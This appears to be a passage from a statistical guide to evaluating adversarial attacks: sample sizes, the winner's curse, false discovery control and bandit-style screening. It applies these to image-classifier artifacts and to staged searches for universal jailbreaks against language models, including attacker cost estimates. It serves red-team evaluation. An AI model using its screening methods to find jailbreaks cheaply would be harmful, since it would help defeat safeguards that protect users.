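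The 384 are different attacks, so the five-point margin applies to the average success rate of everything the attack-writing model produces. To measure each attack separately, Freenor and colleagues ran it 50 times, because the target's answers vary at random. They chose 50 mainly to save computation, and add that further repetitions hardly changed the estimates. That is weak evidence of precision, since after 50 runs one more result can move the rate by at most two points, however far it is from the truth. The margin of error for a single attack with 50 runs is still up to 14 points. (For a classifier like CLIP, which normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, repetition would add nothing, and the tester should use new pictures instead.)

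In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the error by resampling instead of using a formula. Their benchmark has 200 harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, attacks that get a language model to comply with such requests. They drew 1,000 samples of each size tested, from 10 to 200 requests, using the bootstrap, which treats the available data as the population and samples from it repeatedly. The average width of the 95% interval fell steeply up to about 100 requests, then more slowly, reaching 6.21 percentage points at 200.

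The curve has that shape because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would look much the same for any benchmark and doesn't identify a natural stopping point. By the same rule, the interval would be about 9 points wide with 100 requests and 28 with ten. These widths are too small for classifier artifacts, because Huang and colleagues give partial credit for incomplete answers, and partial scores usually vary less than yes/no results. For yes/no results with a true rate of 50%, the interval at 200 inputs is about 14 points wide.

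In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) test attacks that alter images so that commercial models describe something else, using 100 image pairs per model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, their best attack succeeded on 70% of pairs (Wilson interval 60–78%) and the strongest earlier attack on 20% (13–29%), a difference too large to be chance. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same two attacks succeeded on 85% and 84%, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy caution against drawing conclusions from the one-point difference. If both attacks used the same 100 pairs, counting the pairs on which only one succeeded would give a more precise comparison than the two separate intervals.

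Rare successes need larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats them as a case of their own and derives separate formulas for them. If an attack has failed every time, the number of failures needed to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below $F$ is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to attacks that infer a processor's secrets from its memory use. It gives 28, 58 and 298 failures for success rates of 10%, 5% and 1%. The exact formula requires 29, 59 and 299, one more in each case.

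Li and colleagues' results also show that precision improves slowly at intermediate rates. Their interval for one attack's success rate ran from 77% to 98% with 35 attempts, and from 83% to 96% with 100. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for any sample size and is usually somewhat wider than Wilson's. For eight successes out of ten, it runs from 44% to 97%.

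A large sample can still contain too few of the events that matter. *Confidently Wrong* measures how serious a detector's misses are, and reports no figure when there are fewer than ten misses. Similarly, a developer who wants to show that a logo changes fewer than 1% of a classifier's answers needs 299 images if no answers change, 473 if one changes, and 628 if two change.

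## Choosing the best of thousands on noisy scores

A developer who picks one logo in advance and tests it on ten frowning faces gets an estimate of its success rate that is rough but right on average. A search tests 87,000 graphics and keeps those with the highest scores. Some score highly because they work well and others by chance, so the top scores are too high on average.

Suppose that all 87,000 logos have a true success rate of 20%, so that none is better than any other. The chance that a particular logo succeeds on at least eight of ten faces is

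$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.000078$$

Multiplying by 87,000 gives 6.8, so the search would find about seven logos that seem to work at least 80% of the time, though all seven would work only 20% of the time on new faces. Using 20 faces per logo nearly eliminates scores of 80%, but the top logo would still usually score between 60% and 70%. With 100 faces, the top logo would score about 39%, almost twice its true rate.

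This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest of many noisy scores to overstate the true value. Thaler (1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three oil company engineers who wrote in 1971 about auctions for drilling rights. The company that most overestimates a tract tends to win it with the highest bid. The engineers point out, in a passage quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*, that this happens even if the companies' estimates are correct on average.

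The figure of seven flukes assumes that luck varies from logo to logo. This is reasonable if success depends on how a logo combines with a face and a random position. But if the logos have no effect and the model mistakes 20% of frowning faces for smiling ones, all 87,000 logos would get the same score on the same ten faces, and none would stand out. That shared score would depend on how many of the ten faces the model gets wrong.

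The curse can be large even with few candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time for up to 20 rounds, and keep a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The error is smaller on public leaderboards, which usually have more questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the scores of the two tied leaders among 173 entries on a 500-task coding benchmark are 0.9 points too high. The largest corrections among the 14 leaderboards they examined were 3.1 and 3.9 points, both on leaderboards with only 50 tasks.

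### Why the rest of the pool matters

Suppose that 100 of the 87,000 logos have a true success rate of 80%. The table shows what a search with ten faces per logo would find on average, depending on the true success rate of the other logos.

| True success rates | Logos scoring 80% or more | Of these, truly strong | Their average score | Their average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 20% | 7 | 0 | 81% | 20% |
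| 100 at 80%, the rest at 20% | 75 | 68 | 87% | 75% |
| 100 at 80%, the rest at 5% | 68 | 68 | 87% | 80% |

In the second pool, the search finds 68 of the 100 strong logos along with seven flukes. The list scores 87% but is really 75% effective, which is good enough for most attackers. In the third pool, only about one search in 7,000 would turn up a fluke of 80% or more. The scores are still seven points too high because the strong logos that reached 80% were luckier than those that missed it.

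Ten faces are therefore enough in some pools and useless in others, depending on how much the true success rates differ. Hu and Tang derive a formula for this when both the true rates and the errors follow bell curves. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the true rates, $e$ the standard error of each score and $\kappa$ the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, the winner's score overstates its true rate on average by

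$$\kappa\, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

For 87,000 candidates, $\kappa$ is about 4.4. Compared with a pool where every candidate has the same true rate, the overstatement is 71% as large if the true rates vary as much as the errors do, and 32% as large if they vary three times as much. The formula doesn't suit a pool with a few very strong logos and many weak ones, such as the second pool in the table. That pool's true rates have a standard deviation of only two points, yet most of its top scorers really are strong.

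Low scores can mislead as well. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) note in *Inference for Losers* that estimates at the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low. If all the logos truly succeed 20% of the time, about 9,300 of them will still fail on all ten faces, and a developer could wrongly conclude that those logos are harmless.

### Three aims that need different sample sizes

An attacker who needs only some of the strong logos can find them with very few images per logo if the rest of the pool is weak. In the third pool, five faces per logo would be enough. About 33 of the strong logos would succeed on all five, and almost certainly none of the others would.

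Finding the *strongest* logo is much harder. Suppose that one of the 100 strong logos succeeds 85% of the time and the other 99 succeed 80% of the time. With ten faces, about 11 of the 99 will have perfect scores. The best logo has a 20% chance of a perfect score, and would then have to win the tie. A search that breaks ties at random picks it about 1.8% of the time, hardly better than drawing one of the 100 from a hat. To find it nearly 90% of the time would take about 900 faces per logo, if each logo has its own set. Few attackers would need to, since the second-best logo is only five points weaker. (A search can also give more images to promising candidates than to weak ones.)

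The third aim is to state *how strong* the chosen logos are. One way is to use enough images that all 87,000 estimates are likely to be accurate at once. It then doesn't matter which logo the search chooses. For a single logo tested on $n$ independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate $\hat p$ is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

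The chance that at least one of $T$ estimates is off by that much can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most $2Te^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019):

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

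For a margin of ten points and a 5% risk, testing one logo takes 185 images, and testing 87,000 logos takes 754 images per logo. All the logos can share the same 754 images because the union bound holds even if the errors are related. The search would take 65.6 million queries, or about 18 hours at 1,000 a second, instead of the 870,000 queries needed with ten images per logo. The number of images grows with the logarithm of $T$, so a pool ten times larger would need only 115 more per logo. With ten images per logo, the margin that holds for all 87,000 logos is 87 points, which is too wide to be useful.

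These figures are somewhat cautious. The usual normal approximation gives 97 images instead of 185 for a single logo, and about 625 for the whole pool. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) reduce the correction further by focusing on candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. If only 100 logos had such a chance, the number of images needed should be closer to the 415 that the formula gives for a pool of 100.

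*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two errors: a winning score can differ from the chosen option's true value, and it can differ from the true value of the best option. An attacker cares about the first error because they need to know how well the chosen logo will work. A developer estimating the worst case cares about the second, since the search may have missed the strongest logo in the pool.

### Measuring the chosen artifacts on fresh inputs

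Testing the chosen logos again on held-out images shows how strong they are with fewer queries. Testing the 75 finalists from the second pool on 100 new faces each takes 7,500 queries, less than 1% of the number used in the search. The flukes would score around 20% and the strong logos around 80%.

Hu and Tang ran this kind of check by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions. It removed the average bias in the reported improvement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still about as large as a typical real improvement, so detecting small gains would take a few hundred questions.

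The winner's curse returns if someone then uses the fresh scores to pick the best finalist. Among 68 logos that all succeed 80% of the time, the best score on 100 new faces will be about 89%. To avoid this, one can report the finalists' average score or test the final choice on a third set of images.

Keeping images back is a drawback when they are scarce, because choosing on part of the data makes the choice less reliable and measuring on the rest makes the estimate less precise (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019, *Inference on Winners*). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, fix a shortlist and then split a separate set of test items many times. In each split, one part is used to weight the candidates and the other to measure the result. Averaging over the splits uses the items more fully, but the average describes how well this way of choosing performs,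 not the strength of any one candidate.

Qraitem and colleagues measured the final success rates in the web-artifact study on held-out images, so those rates are not inflated by ranking the artifacts on a few images or by choosing the best position for each one. Choosing the best position could cause a large bias by itself. If a logo succeeds 60% of the time in all nine positions and luck varies between positions, the highest of its nine scores on ten images will average 82%.

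The separate test can't improve the search's choice. If the shortlist includes flukes, the final success rate will be correctly low, but the search may have missed stronger artifacts. The success rate on the test images also has sampling error. The "up to 90%" figure is the highest of many results for different models and artifact types, so it may be slightly too high even though each result is unbiased.

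The study reports averages rather than a held-out rate for each artifact, so some of the artifacts it lists may be flukes. The risk is greatest in the two-class tasks, where the search scored each artifact on only ten images from the opposing class. For example, the study lists "SHAPE" for "smiling" and "BURG" for "frowning". Either word could exploit a real quirk of the models or could have scored well by chance. Flukes are much less likely among the country artifacts, because the search scored each on 2,100 images. If all 87,000 logos had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score only about 24% on that many images.

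### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A held-out set gives an unbiased result only if the choice of artifact didn't depend on it. Suppose a researcher measures a logo's success rate on 100 held-out images, changes its size or colour, measures it again, and keeps the best of 20 versions. If all 20 truly succeed 60% of the time, the best will score about 69%, because the researcher used the held-out images to choose it.

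Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated random data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They chose 500 features that seemed related to the labels in both the training set and the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the same 10,000 held-out examples, because each feature had a slight chance relationship with the labels and the classifier combined the effects of all 500.

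Dwork and colleagues propose a program that controls access to the held-out set. If a result on the training set roughly matches the held-out result, the program confirms the match and reveals nothing else. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The researcher can ask a huge number of questions as long as the two results rarely disagree. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit on disagreements as roughly the square of the number of held-out examples.

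The guarantee needs far more images than most artifact searches use. For 87,000 questions, a ten-point margin and up to 100 disagreements, the formula of Dwork and colleagues gives about 32,000 images, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Using a new set of images for the final measurement is simpler in practice. Competition organisers face the same problem when entrants submit repeatedly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses it by updating an entrant's score only when a new submission clearly beats the previous best.

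### Shrinking scores towards the average

One can also correct the scores without any new images. If a logo scores far above the rest of the pool, some of its lead is probably luck, so a better estimate lies between its score $\hat p$ and the pool's average $\bar p$:

$$\tilde p = \bar p + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\hat p - \bar p)$$

If all 87,000 logos have a true success rate of 20%, $s$ is zero and the formula correctly gives 20% for every logo. It fails badly in the pool with 100 strong logos, where $s$ is two points and $e$ is about 12.6, so the formula keeps only 2.5% of each logo's lead over the average. A logo that succeeds on all ten faces gets an estimate of 22%, although nearly every such logo has a true rate of 80%.

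The formula assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, and a small group of very strong logos violates this. Andrews and colleagues make the same point about estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, where researchers commonly use this kind of correction. The correction removes the winner's curse if the assumed distribution matches the true one, but otherwise it may not.

A more flexible correction uses the shape of the whole distribution of scores. For two of the pools, the table shows the average number of logos that would get each high score on ten faces.

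| Successes out of ten | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logos at 20% | 479 | 68 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 100 at 80%, the rest at 20% | 487 | 88 | 37 | 27 | 11 |

The numbers fall steeply in the first pool, as they would from luck alone, but level off in the second, which suggests that some logos there really are strong. A searcher can therefore learn a lot about a pool from the scores already collected. A searcher who knew that the second pool consists of these two groups could estimate the true rate at about 70% for logos with eight successes, 79% for nine and 80% for ten.

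Tweedie's formula does something similar without assuming what the groups are. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a review of methods in genetics, gives it for a score $z$ measured in standard errors, with normally distributed noise:

$$E(\mu \mid z) = z + \frac{d}{dz} \log p(z)$$

Here $\mu$ is the true value and $p(z)$ describes how common each score is. The correction is large where high scores quickly become rare, because the slope is steeply negative there, and small where their frequency levels off. The method works poorly with ten images, because there are only eleven possible scores and their errors aren't normal. It would suit the country task better.

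No correction of this kind can detect an error that all the candidates share. If the classifier happens to be easy to fool on the ten faces, every score is too high, and so is the average towards which the scores shrink. In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage removed most of the bias averaged over all the runs with 16 questions, but errors of up to 8.5 points remained within individual settings for this reason. When every logo has the same number of images, shrinkage also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it improves the estimates without changing which logo is chosen.

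### Limiting the share of flukes

Someone who wants a reliable list of artifacts may care less about each success rate than about how many entries are flukes. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false entries in the list, counting an empty list as zero. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from 1995, which *Multiple testing* (2026) describes. It works as follows for 87,000 logos:

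1. Decide what counts as a fluke, for example a logo with a true success rate of 20% or less.
2. For each logo, compute a p-value, the chance that a logo with a true rate of exactly 20% would score at least as well.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k / 87{,}000$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false discovery rate, and keep the first $k$ logos.

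In the pool with 100 strong logos, 75 logos score at least eight out of ten. A score of eight has a p-value of 0.000078. This is below the limit for the 75th logo, which is 0.000086 with $\alpha$ at 10%, so the procedure keeps all 75. On average about 9% of them are flukes, close to the permitted 10%. If all the logos truly succeed 20% of the time, only about seven reach eight out of ten. The limit for the seventh is 0.000008, well below the p-value for a score of eight, so the procedure almost always correctly returns an empty list.

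With so few images, the procedure can be stricter than intended. Lowering $\alpha$ to 5% removes every logo with eight successes, including 30 strong ones, and leaves the 38 with nine or ten. The expected share of flukes falls to about 1%, below the permitted 5%. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (Heller and Gur, 2011) describes this problem for data with few possible values and proposes less conservative procedures.

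Ten images are also too few to support stronger claims. Testing whether logos succeed more than half the time means computing p-values for a true rate of 50%. Even a perfect score then has a p-value of about 0.001, so with $\alpha$ at 10% the procedure would keep no logos unless at least 850 had perfect scores.

According to *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), the procedure's guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Testing all the logos on the same images tends to make their scores rise and fall together, but this doesn't prove that they have the required kind of dependence. A variant from 2001 works under any dependence, but for 87,000 logos it makes the limits about 12 times stricter. At 10%, it would keep only the 11 logos with perfect scores.

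Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the average over many possible sets of images. The number of flukes might range from none in one set to hundreds in an unusually easy one. The procedure also counts a logo with a true rate of 21% as a genuine discovery, so a list with few flukes may still contain weak artifacts.

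## Screening first and confirming later

A search that tests every logo on ten faces uses most of its queries on weak logos. Suppose a pool of 1,024 logos contains one that succeeds 80% of the time, 23 that succeed 60% of the time, and 1,000 that succeed 20% of the time. Testing each on ten faces takes 10,240 queries, and 10,000 of them go to the weakest logos. A logo that fails on its first five faces is almost certainly not the best one, because the best logo would do that only once in 3,125 tries, but the search still tests it on five more. Telling the best logo from the 23 runners-up is much harder, yet those 24 logos get only 240 queries in total. As a result, the logo with the highest score is the best one only about 28% of the time, and is nearly always a runner-up otherwise.

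It makes more sense to give each logo a few tests, drop those that do badly, and spend the remaining queries on the rest.

### The slot machine problem

Statisticians call this task *best-arm identification*, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player faces a row of machines with unknown chances of paying out, has a fixed number of plays, and must then name the best machine. Here each logo is a machine, and a play means pasting the logo onto a new face and running the classifier. A play wins if the classifier returns the target class.

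In the older version of the problem, the player's winnings along the way also count. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, the harm to every patient who gets the worse treatment counts. When a company tests cosmetics before selling one, only the quality of the final product matters. Searching for artifacts on a private copy of a classifier is like the cosmetics trial, since a failed query does no more harm than a successful one.

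The difficulty depends on the gaps between the candidates. If $p^*$ is the best success rate and $p_i$ the rate of logo $i$, the gap is $\Delta_i = p^* - p_i$, and telling the two logos apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta_i^2$ tests. Equal allocation has to give all $K$ logos enough tests for the smallest gap, so its cost grows with $K/\Delta_{\min}^2$. A search that can stop testing a logo early has a cost that grows with

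$$H_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where the best logo counts as having the smallest gap. In the example, $K/\Delta_{\min}^2$ is $1{,}024/0.2^2 = 25{,}600$. The top 24 logos contribute 600 to $H_1$ and the other 1,000 contribute about 2,780, for a total of 3,380. Neither figure is a number of queries, because both leave out constants, but they suggest that a flexible search could need roughly an eighth as many.

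### Successive halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a simple method called sequential or successive halving. It divides the budget equally among rounds. Each round tests all the remaining candidates equally often, then drops the worse half. With 1,024 logos and a budget of 10,240 queries, there are ten rounds of 1,024 queries each.

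| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logos left | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| New tests per logo | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Tests per logo so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |

The two finalists get 1,023 tests each, compared with ten under equal allocation, for the same total.

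Halving is most likely to lose the best logo in the first round, which tests each logo on only one face. The best logo fails on that face 20% of the time. When it does, about 214 other logos succeed, and the search fills the remaining 298 or so places at random from the 810 that failed. The first round therefore eliminates the best logo in about 13% of searches. The second round eliminates it in another 2%, and later rounds almost never do. Overall, halving finds the best logo in about 85% of searches, three times as often as equal allocation.

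These figures assume that chance affects each logo's results separately. If the first round tests every logo on the same face, and that face is unusually easy or hard to relabel, nearly all the logos will tie and the first cut will be close to random. A searcher can reduce this risk by starting with three or four tests per logo and using fewer rounds. Audibert and colleagues' method, successive rejects, drops one candidate at a time instead of half of them each round. With the same budget, it would test each logo twice before the first rejection and give the last two logos 658 tests each.

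Halving also needs many more pictures. Testing a classifier like CLIP on the same picture again adds no information, so testing a finalist 1,023 times requires 1,023 different faces or positions. A searcher with only 20 frowning faces would run out in the fifth round.

Halving a pool of 87,000 logos takes 17 rounds, and therefore at least 17 tests per logo, or 1.48 million queries. With a budget of ten tests per logo, the standard formula rounds the number of tests per logo in the first round down to zero. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by running halving on random subsets of the pool, starting with small subsets and making them larger. *Box Thirding* (2026) proposes another method, which can stop at any time, for budgets too small to test every candidate properly. Random subsets work well if the pool contains many good candidates. If 100 of the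 87,000 logos are strong, a random tenth of the pool will contain about ten of them.

Graphics processors handle pictures in batches, which could be a problem for a method that needs each result before choosing the next test. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii, 2024) adapts halving to batches of a fixed size. This is fairly natural, since halving only makes decisions at the end of a round.

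### What the theory guarantees

Audibert and colleagues proved an upper limit on how often successive rejects returns the wrong candidate. Number the candidates from best to worst and let $H_2$ be the largest value of $i/\Delta_i^2$. With $n$ queries, the chance of an error is at most

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{n-K}{L_K\, H_2}\right), \qquad L_K = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K} \frac1i$$

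The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each way a worse candidate could outscore the best one, then adds up the probabilities. The error falls exponentially as the budget grows, and the searcher doesn't need to know the gaps in advance. Zhao and colleagues show that the error for halving also falls exponentially with $n/H_2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

The limit is far too cautious for planning a search. In the example, $H_2$ is about 2,840 and $L_K$ is about 7.0. With 10,240 queries, the formula gives a number far above 1, which guarantees nothing, although halving succeeds about 85% of the time. Bringing the limit down to 5% would take about 323,000 queries. The limit is still useful for showing how the number of queries needed depends on the number of candidates and the size of the gaps.

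There is little room for a better general method. Karnin and colleagues proved that halving comes within a doubly logarithmic factor (the logarithm of a logarithm) of the best limit known at the time. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) then proved, in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, that no method can remove the remaining logarithm of $K$, as many researchers had expected a future method to do. For any method, there is at least one problem on which its error is at least about $\exp(-n/(H \log K))$, where $H$ is the sum of the inverse squared gaps. Methods that reject candidates in stages already reach this rate.

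Most attackers don't need the single best artifact, and the theory is more favourable for them. Zhao and colleagues show that halving returns a candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the best much more easily if many candidates are that good. Their measure of difficulty is

$$H_2(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{g(\varepsilon/2)} \max_{i > g(\varepsilon)} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $g(\varepsilon)$ is the number of candidates within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If 100 of 87,000 logos succeed 80% of the time and the rest 20%, the difficulty is about 2,400, a hundredth of what it would be with a single strong logo. The searcher must still have enough queries to tell the strong logos from the weak ones, so this doesn't make the whole search a hundred times cheaper.

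### Gains in choosing prompts

The closest tested use is prompt selection, in which a developer compares several instructions for a language model to find the one that most often produces correct answers. It has the same structure as artifact search because each query tests one candidate on one input.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, compared five ways of dividing the budget. Two of them belong to a family called UCB, for upper confidence bound, which always tests the candidate that could plausibly be the best. If a candidate has average score $Q$ after $N$ tests, and the search has reached step $t$, the standard version picks the highest value of

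$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

The second term is a bonus for candidates with few tests, and $c$ sets its size. The other version, UCB-E, comes from Audibert and colleagues and explores more. The table shows F1 scores on two classification tasks. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

| Method | Jailbreak detection, 25 tests per prompt | Jailbreak detection, 50 tests | Lie detection, 25 tests | Lie detection, 50 tests |
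|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Successive halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Every other method beat equal allocation in all four comparisons. UCB also beat halving each time, by one to five points, but the scores come from three trials with 150 test examples, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

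Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, found the opposite ranking. They used 150 queries to choose among 30 prompts, on 12 tasks, and repeated each search 20 times. With GPT-3.5, halving gave prompts that scored 15% higher on average than those from equal allocation and 5% higher than those from UCB. They argue that UCB suits the older problem, where rewards earned during the search count. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) also reports that methods with fixed phases do better in numerical tests. The evidence that uneven allocation helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one version of it.

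The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. Shi and colleagues also tested a method from the 2023 paper that can reject a candidate after any test, not just at the end of a round. It beat equal allocation by 12% with five queries per prompt and by 9.7% with ten. With 30 per prompt, all the methods did about equally well. They chose the 12 tasks to exclude those where every prompt does well or every prompt fails, so the average gain on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. Uneven allocation may help more with 87,000 logos than with 30 prompts, because weak candidates use up a larger share of the budget in the larger pool.

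When there were more prompts (150) than queries (100), Shi and colleagues used embeddings to share information between similar prompts. One version groups the prompts into clusters, finds the best cluster, and searches inside it. The other fits a model that predicts a prompt's score from its embedding, and uses the predictions to decide which prompts to drop. Both outperformed two earlier embedding-based methods by 16% to 45% on average.

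### A three-stage funnel

The largest recent example of staged testing comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on four language models. They wanted to find *universal* ones, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas, or domains. Each domain has 72 requests. The candidates go through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

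1. Test every candidate on 8 requests, and keep it if it succeeds on at least 50%.
2. Test the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that succeed on at least 50%.
3. Test the remaining candidates on all 72 requests, and count those that succeed on at least 75%.

Running all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million tests. The first stage takes 240,000, a ninth as many, and the later stages test only the candidates that remain.

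A screen can drop good candidates or pass bad ones, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of each. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% fails the first stage if it succeeds on three or fewer of the eight requests:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{8}{k}\, 0.75^k\, 0.25^{8-k} \approx 2.7\%$$

A candidate with a true success rate of 20% succeeds on four or more, and so passes, 5.6% of the time. The second stage drops another 0.2% of the candidates at 75% and lets through 0.1% of those at 20%. Setting both early thresholds well below the final 75% keeps the loss of good candidates small.

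The 72 requests in the last stage include the 8 and 24 from the earlier stages, so only 40 of them are new. Candidates reached this stage partly by doing well on the earlier 32, which makes their final scores slightly too high. The low early thresholds limit this bias. For a candidate with a true rate of 65%, the bias adds less than one percentage point on average.

Using the same test to select candidates and to report their success rates causes a larger error. About 21% of candidates with a true rate of 70% would succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests by luck, while about 45% of those with a true rate of exactly 75% would succeed on fewer than 54. The list of universal jailbreaks therefore probably includes some that would succeed on less than 75% of new requests and omits others that would succeed on more. Measuring the selected candidates on a held-out set of requests would remove the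 bias.

Mistakes in judging the answers may matter even more. Software decides whether a model has complied, and in a comparison with human judgements it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. These errors varied a lot between domains, but if they were spread evenly, a candidate would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. The first screen would drop 21% of candidates with a true rate of 75%, rather than 2.7%. Tests of classifier artifacts avoid this problem because the classifier returns a label that needs no interpretation.

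### What screening saves

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak. In their calculation, the attacker screens candidates one at a time on 8 requests, runs a larger test to confirm each one that passes, and stops at the first success.

The size of the larger test follows from two requirements. A candidate whose true rate is only $\tau = 0.75$ should pass at most 5% of the time, and one whose rate is higher by $\delta = 0.10$ should pass at least 80% of the time. With $n$ tests, the first requirement puts the pass mark at least 1.645 standard errors above 0.75. The second puts it at least 0.842 standard errors below 0.85. The smallest suitable test is the one where the two limits meet:

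$$0.75 + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}} = 0.85 - 0.842\,\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.1875} + 0.842\sqrt{0.1275}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 102.6$$

which rounds up to 103. Halving the margin $\delta$ to five points would raise the number to 441.

The pass mark in this derivation is about 82%, but the cost estimate uses 75%, or 78 successes out of 103. With the lower mark, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 75% would have about a 48% chance of passing instead of 5%. Timm and colleagues adjust success rates before this step, which lowers this chance to about 37%. The estimated costs are therefore too low for an attacker who wants to keep it at 5%.

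The full formula is

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \left[K_1 + \bar s\,(K_2 - K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a test, $K_1 = 8$ is the size of the screen and $K_2 = 103$ is the size of the confirmation test. The formula counts the 8 screening results towards the 103. The average chance of passing the screen is $\bar s$, so the square bracket gives the average number of tests per candidate. The pool has $V$ candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both the screen and the confirmation test. If the average candidate has a 1% chance of passing both, the attacker has to try about 100 candidates. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-copies, since ten versions of one idea give fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

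If 5% of candidates pass the screen, the average candidate takes $8 + 0.05 \times 95 = 12.75$ tests instead of 103. Screening saves more when fewer candidates pass, up to a factor of $103/8$, or about 13. For requests about chemical threats, screening lowered the estimated cost from 719 to 102 dollars with Grok 4.5, and from about 3,300 to 307 dollars with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These reductions, by factors of about 7 and 11, would fit pass rates of roughly 7% and 2%.

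Timm and colleagues then varied the size of the screen. For each size, the table gives their median cost over the five domains and the error rates calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Requests in the screen | Successes needed | Candidates at 75% lost | Candidates at 20% passed | Cost in dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost in dollars, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | – | 0% | 100% | 3,300 | 925 |
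| 1 | 1 | 25% | 20% | 323 | 129 |
| 2 | 1 | 6% | 36% | 452 | 177 |
| 3 | 2 | 16% | 10% | 285 | 122 |
| 5 | 3 | 10% | 5.8% | 302 | 130 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.7% | 5.6% | 393 | 164 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 470 | 187 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 667 | 244 |
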